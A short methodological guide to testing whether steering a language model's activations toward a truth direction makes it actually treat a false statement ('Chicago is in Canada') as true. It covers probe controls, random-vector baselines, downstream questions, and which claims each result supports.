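Suppose a researcher steers "Chicago is in Canada" towards truth at layer 14, at the full stop. The steering vector v is the difference between the average activations of true and false statements. A truth probe with weights w′ reads the same position at layer 18, and its score rises. The researcher wants to know whether the model now treats the statement as true, and could run these checks in order:

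1. Test the layer-18 probe without steering, on new topics and on negated statements such as "Chicago is not in Canada". If it fails, the steered reading isn't worth pursuing.
2. Test the code. At zero strength, no score should change. At other strengths, a linear probe's score at layer 14 should change by exactly the predicted amount.
3. Sweep the strength from −2 to 2 class gaps and subtract α(w′·v) from the change at layer 18. If nothing remains, the probe has only detected the added vector.
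4. Repeat the sweep with a few hundred random vectors matched in length and variance, and a few hundred matched in w′·v. If the intervening layers contribute as much for these, their response isn't specific to the truth direction.
5. Write passages that lead the model to accept the statement, such as a news story in which Canada annexes Chicago. Compare prompted and steered runs that give the answer TRUE the same probability. If the steered runs score much higher, the probe's natural scale no longer applies.
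6. Ask the model whether the statement is true, then ask questions that depend on it, such as which currency Chicago's shops use. If only the first answer changes, steering may simply have made the word TRUE more likely.
7. If the answers change, clamp later neurons to their natural ranges and repeat. If the answers revert, the steering probably worked through a hidden pathway.

A validation probe would help rule out noise in the first probe's weights, and a refitted probe could show whether the original falsehood is still readable. These probes can't replace steps 5 to 7, because they don't measure what the model does with the activation.

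| Result | Wording it permits |
|---|---|
| The score rose only by the direct contribution | "The added vector was still readable at layer 18." |
| The intervening layers added more than they did for random vectors, but the answers stayed the same | "Steering made layers 15 to 18 add to the truth probe's score." |
| TRUE became more likely, but steered and prompted runs had different scores | "Steering made the model more likely to answer TRUE. The probe's score also rose, but its size can't be compared with natural scores." |
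| Scores agreed with prompted runs, the related answers changed too, and clamping did not reverse them | "On these tests, the model treated the steered statement much as it treats statements it accepts." |

Reporting a probability, such as a 0.9 chance that the model accepts the statement, would also require testing the probe's calibration on many steered runs.
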